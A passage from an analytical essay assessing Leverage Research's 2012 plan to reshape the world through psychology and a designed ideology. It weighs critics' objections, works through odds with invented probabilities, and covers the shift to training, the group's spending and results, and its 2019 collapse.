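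Porter also thought the plan ignored the people already in power. In his view, most of them were reasonably responsible and had usually got there through boring hard work and by keeping the support of voters, investors or colleagues who could remove them. A group that wanted to guide the world would have to replace these people, advise them or make them irrelevant, and those in power would pay close attention if the group began to succeed. Porter compared the plan to the myth of the manipulator who rises by exploiting other people's psychology. He thought Leverage had made the manipulator an altruist but still underestimated how well everyone else understands psychology.

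Several readers found Porter's view of powerful people naive, and one was fairly sure that sociopaths were overrepresented among them. The criticism may be fair, but it doesn't help the plan, because ruthless people would probably fight harder than responsible ones to keep their positions.

Other critics objected to particular steps. They said that the plan left a gap between growing the organisation and solving the world's problems, that contagious ideas change as they spread, and that the boxes about optimal societies came before any proof of the psychology. Better evidence for the psychology might have answered the last objection, but it would not have answered the first two.

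The shortest criticism was a joke by the pseudonymous writer gwern: "You are a parody of the SIAI, and I claim my five pounds." SIAI was the Singularity Institute, and "I claim my five pounds" alludes to an old British newspaper competition in which readers won money for recognising a man in the street. The joke stung because Leverage did resemble the institute. Both groups were small, worked outside mainstream academia, and asked donors to support unusual ideas for the sake of humanity's future.

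Another reader developed the comparison in an imaginary dialogue, in which a Leverage researcher answers a sceptic much as LessWrong readers answered people who doubted the danger of AI, by telling him to do the reading and dismissing the experts who disagree. The writer later said he was criticising LessWrong, not Leverage. One commenter admitted that the familiar replies looked far less convincing when a Leverage researcher gave them. This suggests that some readers were harder on Leverage's ambitions than on similar ambitions they were used to, though it doesn't show that either Leverage or LessWrong was wrong.

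### The case for trying anyway

Anders did not present the plan as finished, and he asked his critics for better steps. Hesketh-Rowe gave a fuller defence in 2019. She said Leverage had meant the plan as "a way to orient on the scale of the problems", but people had misread it as a series of predictions and fixed steps that Leverage was confident it could achieve alone. She argued that writing down very long-term goals can expose the assumptions in a person's current thinking, and said Leverage had expected to need a lot of help and to change its plans as it learned.

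She joined long after 2012, but her account fits Anders's request for suggestions. It makes sense to show a draft with a weak middle to people who might improve it, but it is harder to defend using that draft to represent an organisation publicly when it wants recruits and donors.

The best argument for the plan came from a LessWrong commenter who was ambivalent about it. He thought that successful work on general methods might do far more good than work on any single problem. He accepted that the odds of success were "punishingly low", but pointed out that they would be even lower if nobody tried. He acknowledged that a failed attempt would use up time and money that could have done good elsewhere, but thought it would probably use up no more than playing World of Warcraft.

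Some of Leverage's recruits, though, would probably have done something useful elsewhere. Nevin Freeman, for example, had been funding work on AI before he funded Anders. Leverage also competed with effective altruist organisations for staff, and Leverage Research says that it hired four of the 18 people on a summer fellowship run by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Leverage Research calls the attitude behind the project "heroic responsibility". Anders and many of his colleagues tried to take as much responsibility as possible for the world's problems, and they never ruled out a problem for good as too hard or out of scope. This helps explain why the flowchart ended with the removal of scarcity and disease. It also made stopping harder, because they no longer accepted difficulty as a final reason to give up.

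### Testing the argument with numbers

Suppose the plan had six steps: understand the mind, design a beneficial ideology, spread it, keep its holders benevolent, gain power and use the power well. Using invented probabilities, if each step had a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the whole plan would have about a 1.6% chance of working. If each step had an 80% chance, the plan would have about a 26% chance.

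Even a 1.6% chance of success might be enough to justify the plan. At those odds, it is a better bet than a direct project that costs the same and is certain to do some good if the plan's success would do more than 64 times as much good. At 26%, it would need to do only about four times as much. Ending scarcity and disease would easily exceed both thresholds. Partial success could also be valuable, since a real advance in psychology would help people even if nobody ever designed an ideology. But a group that completed the first five steps and then used its power badly would have done more harm than good.

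A backup route helps less than it seems to if it leads to the same later steps. If Leverage's backup plan offered a second way through the first three steps, with the same 50% odds at each, the chance of getting through them would rise from 12.5% to about 23%, and the chance of completing the whole plan from 1.6% to 2.9%. Even a backup certain to get through the first three steps could not raise the overall chance above 12.5%, because Leverage would still have to keep people benevolent, gain power and use it well.

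The size of the payoff can't make up for not knowing the odds. With so little evidence, a supporter could reasonably give each step an 80% chance of success and a critic 10%, which would make the critic's estimate of overall success one in a million. A large enough payoff makes even those odds look attractive, but it does the same for every other plan to save the world, so it gives no reason to choose this one. The potential payoff does justify spending a modest amount to find out whether the first step works. Leverage's early funders could defend their donations on that basis if Leverage then ran the test.

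### From saving the world to training people

By June 2014 Leverage had decided that "psychologically-informed training" was highly promising. Leverage says it was offered a $10 million venture fund to test its ideas about project design, but turned it down to concentrate on training. It spent most of the next year checking its hypotheses and made psychology its main focus from May 2015, although researchers could still choose other projects.

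This aim was more modest than designing an ideology for enormous numbers of people, and easier to check, because you can test whether someone has improved after training. It also led to a specific commitment. According to Laurenson, Anders promised Peter Thiel in 2017, while raising money for the for-profit training company Paradigm Academy, that Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline, within three years. Freeman told her that the group hoped to learn what makes a handful of people "super-competent", with Elon Musk as the example.

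Leverage could keep the promise by recruiting ten people who were already excellent. That would show it was good at spotting talent, but it would have to create masters to show that its psychology worked.

Laurenson identifies four people who held the title at Leverage: the founder of its sociology group, a visiting bodywork teacher, a meditation teacher, and Anders. The bodywork teacher already had his methods when he arrived, and the sociologist had begun his main line of research before he joined. The meditation teacher developed his own school during his years at Leverage, so he is the most likely example of a master Leverage helped to create, but nothing shows that its training was responsible. Laurenson doesn't say whether any of the four counted towards the ten, and the collaboration ended before the three years were up.

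A former member told her that masters had a "halo", and that a "blind spot around people's character and ethics" had given power to people with questionable morals. The 2012 plan needed Leverage to recognise people who would stay benevolent once they had power. If this one person's judgement is right, Leverage was bad at that even among its own staff.

### What Leverage spent and produced

Leverage 1.0 had 45 people at its largest. Leverage Research estimates the total effort at 140 person-years and the cost at $3.8 million, not counting the for-profit companies, which paid for themselves. The spending figure is plausible, since throwaway found $2.02 million of spending between 2012 and 2016 in public filings, plus $310,000 by an associated institute. This was cheap for an attempt to solve the world's largest problems. The years that capable people put in were probably worth more than the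 money.

In 2018, throwaway listed Leverage's larger results as work on Connection Theory, help with altruists' productivity, early research on which causes matter most, contributions to a class at the Center for Applied Rationality, and the two effective altruism summits. Leverage's website had seven blog posts. One commenter complained that Leverage had "achieved extraordinarily little" for a group with full-time staff and most of a decade to work. Hesketh-Rowe replied with a long list of research topics and training techniques, and a rough estimate that Leverage and Paradigm had given about 400 people some training and worked with about 60 in depth. Those figures don't show whether the training worked.

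Members also founded Reserve, a financial technology company whose cryptoasset had a market value of over $60 million in June 2026, according to Laurenson. The money came too late to support Leverage 1.0. Reserve and the summits are real achievements, but neither shows that Leverage understood the mind better than other people.

Leverage's claims for its psychology are much larger. In *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024), Anders describes most or all of the mind with six simple rules, including Connection Theory's law about belief and a rule that people's basic goals never change. He reports that the researchers identified no violations of the rules and found that people could learn dramatically faster and "become substantially smarter".

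He gives no test scores or comparison groups for these claims, and he accepts that nobody should expect the old data to provide solid enough evidence. He leaves it to future researchers to confirm or refute the findings, but predicts that they will meet apparent counterexamples and discover "on brief examination" that these are not counterexamples. This makes it too easy to explain failures away, as was also true of the early tests of Connection Theory.

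### Why members might have been mistaken

In 2022, Jeff Kaufman, who knew several of the founding members through effective altruism and rationality meetups in Boston, suggested that Leverage had most likely made no deep discoveries. He had read the early paper on Connection Theory and four later research reports, and found nothing in them to support former members' belief that they had made such discoveries.

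According to Kaufman, Leverage stopped seeing publication as a way to get good feedback after Connection Theory was poorly received. Its members lived and worked together, their ideas moved away from those of other researchers, and they came to feel that outsiders lacked the background to judge them. This let them work faster, but they could no longer tell whether their findings were new or useful. Although Kaufman didn't consider them poor thinkers, he thought people without good feedback very often do work that isn't useful while believing that it is. He blamed much the same problem for academic psychology's failed replications.

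Leverage disagreed with his conclusion. Its staff give a simpler reason for the lack of publications, saying that explaining unusual research takes time they preferred to spend on more research. Hesketh-Rowe wrote in 2019 that she was optimistic but did not know whether Leverage 1.0 had been a good use of resources, and she suggested that most outsiders should also conclude that they didn't know. A reader found this advice jarring from an organisation that had taken its early work offline.

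Kaufman's explanation is more convincing, partly because Leverage Research says its optimism came "more and more from internal sources" over the years. But it is still an inference from how little the group published, and a secretive group that had made important discoveries might have published just as little.

Kaufman and Anders agreed on a bet that could provide some outside evidence, since Leverage can't decide the result itself. Anders wins if, by October 1, 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on its research from before 2019 has at least 100 citations from people who have never worked there. The loser gives $100 to a charity of the winner's choice. Citations measure influence rather than truth, so the result won't show whether the research was correct.

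### The collapse and Leverage's own verdict

Anders dissolved the collaboration on June 30, 2019. Leverage Research gives three main causes: the leaders were inexperienced, coordination between teams broke down, and a late line of psychological research increased the divisions and seemed to be harming some of the researchers.

The failure of coordination is the most revealing part of the record because the plan needed an enormous number of people to coordinate their activities. Leverage had studied coordination throughout the project, yet it "certainly failed", in its own words, "despite working with fewer than fifty people". A larger movement might have had better managers or clearer rules, but it would also have had many more people to keep together.

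Leverage Research now says that the project was "certainly hubristic, in a sense, and we were laid low". But it remains hopeful about the same problems and wants others to continue the research in "a form more suited to victory".

In April 2022, Leverage published an inquiry that led to more specific admissions. The inquiry dealt mainly with former members' experiences and estimated that three to five of about 45 people had had very negative ones. Leverage also used it to identify several strategic mistakes, including the lack of a specific vision for the organisation, too little central direction, too little public engagement, disdain for conventional wisdom and an "overfocus on psychological solutions". The lack of a specific vision is surprising for a group that had published a flowchart of the world's future, but perhaps the chart described where humanity should end up much more clearly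 than what Leverage itself should do.

A Paradigm board member led the inquiry, according to LessWrong's wiki, so it was not independent. Two former members who took part told Laurenson that it had "whitewashed" the project. This is good reason to doubt its estimate of the harm. The strategic criticisms are more believable, because Leverage had little to gain by inventing them.

### Which charges the record supports

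Later critics made a stronger charge of grandiosity. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), written anonymously by a friend of several members, described a group that meant to "literally take over US and/or global governance" and saw itself as the only real chance of saving the world. One commenter doubted that many members had believed this, and another former employee did not recognise the post's general picture of Leverage. The 2012 plan did include gaining enough power to guide the world, but the claim that members saw Leverage as the only hope depends mainly on what they said in private.

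In 2026, Morris argued that Anders's goals were "non-actionable and generic" rather than too ambitious. He was discussing the chart of Anders's teenage life plan. His criticism fits the 2012 flowchart less well, because the flowchart at least proposed a route through psychology and ideology. Morris also remarked that Leverage never seemed to accomplish anything measurable, which is fair as a comment on the psychology but too sweeping overall, given the summits and Reserve. He found little evidence that anyone, including Anders, had become as effective as Musk.

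The record supports the complaint that Leverage drew the later boxes too soon, because other people have yet to confirm its psychology. It also supports the complaint about the missing middle. Leverage did study what makes ideas spread, but Anders writes that this mostly turned into research on clear communication. He adds that the researchers' individualism led them to neglect groups until near the end. An ideology for millions of people would have required a lot of work on both subjects.

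Leverage never got far enough to test whether a beneficial ideology would go bad as it spread, or whether people in power would stop the group. Porter's broader claim, that no psychological theory could do what the plan required, is also untested.

The failure also doesn't prove that the plan was a bad bet in 2012. With the invented numbers, the optimist's version fails 74% of the time and the pessimist's 98%, so failure alone only slightly favors the pessimist. Leverage also ended without showing outsiders that it had completed even the first step, which is stronger evidence. That result is two and a half times as likely if the first step had a 50% chance of success as if it had an 80% chance.
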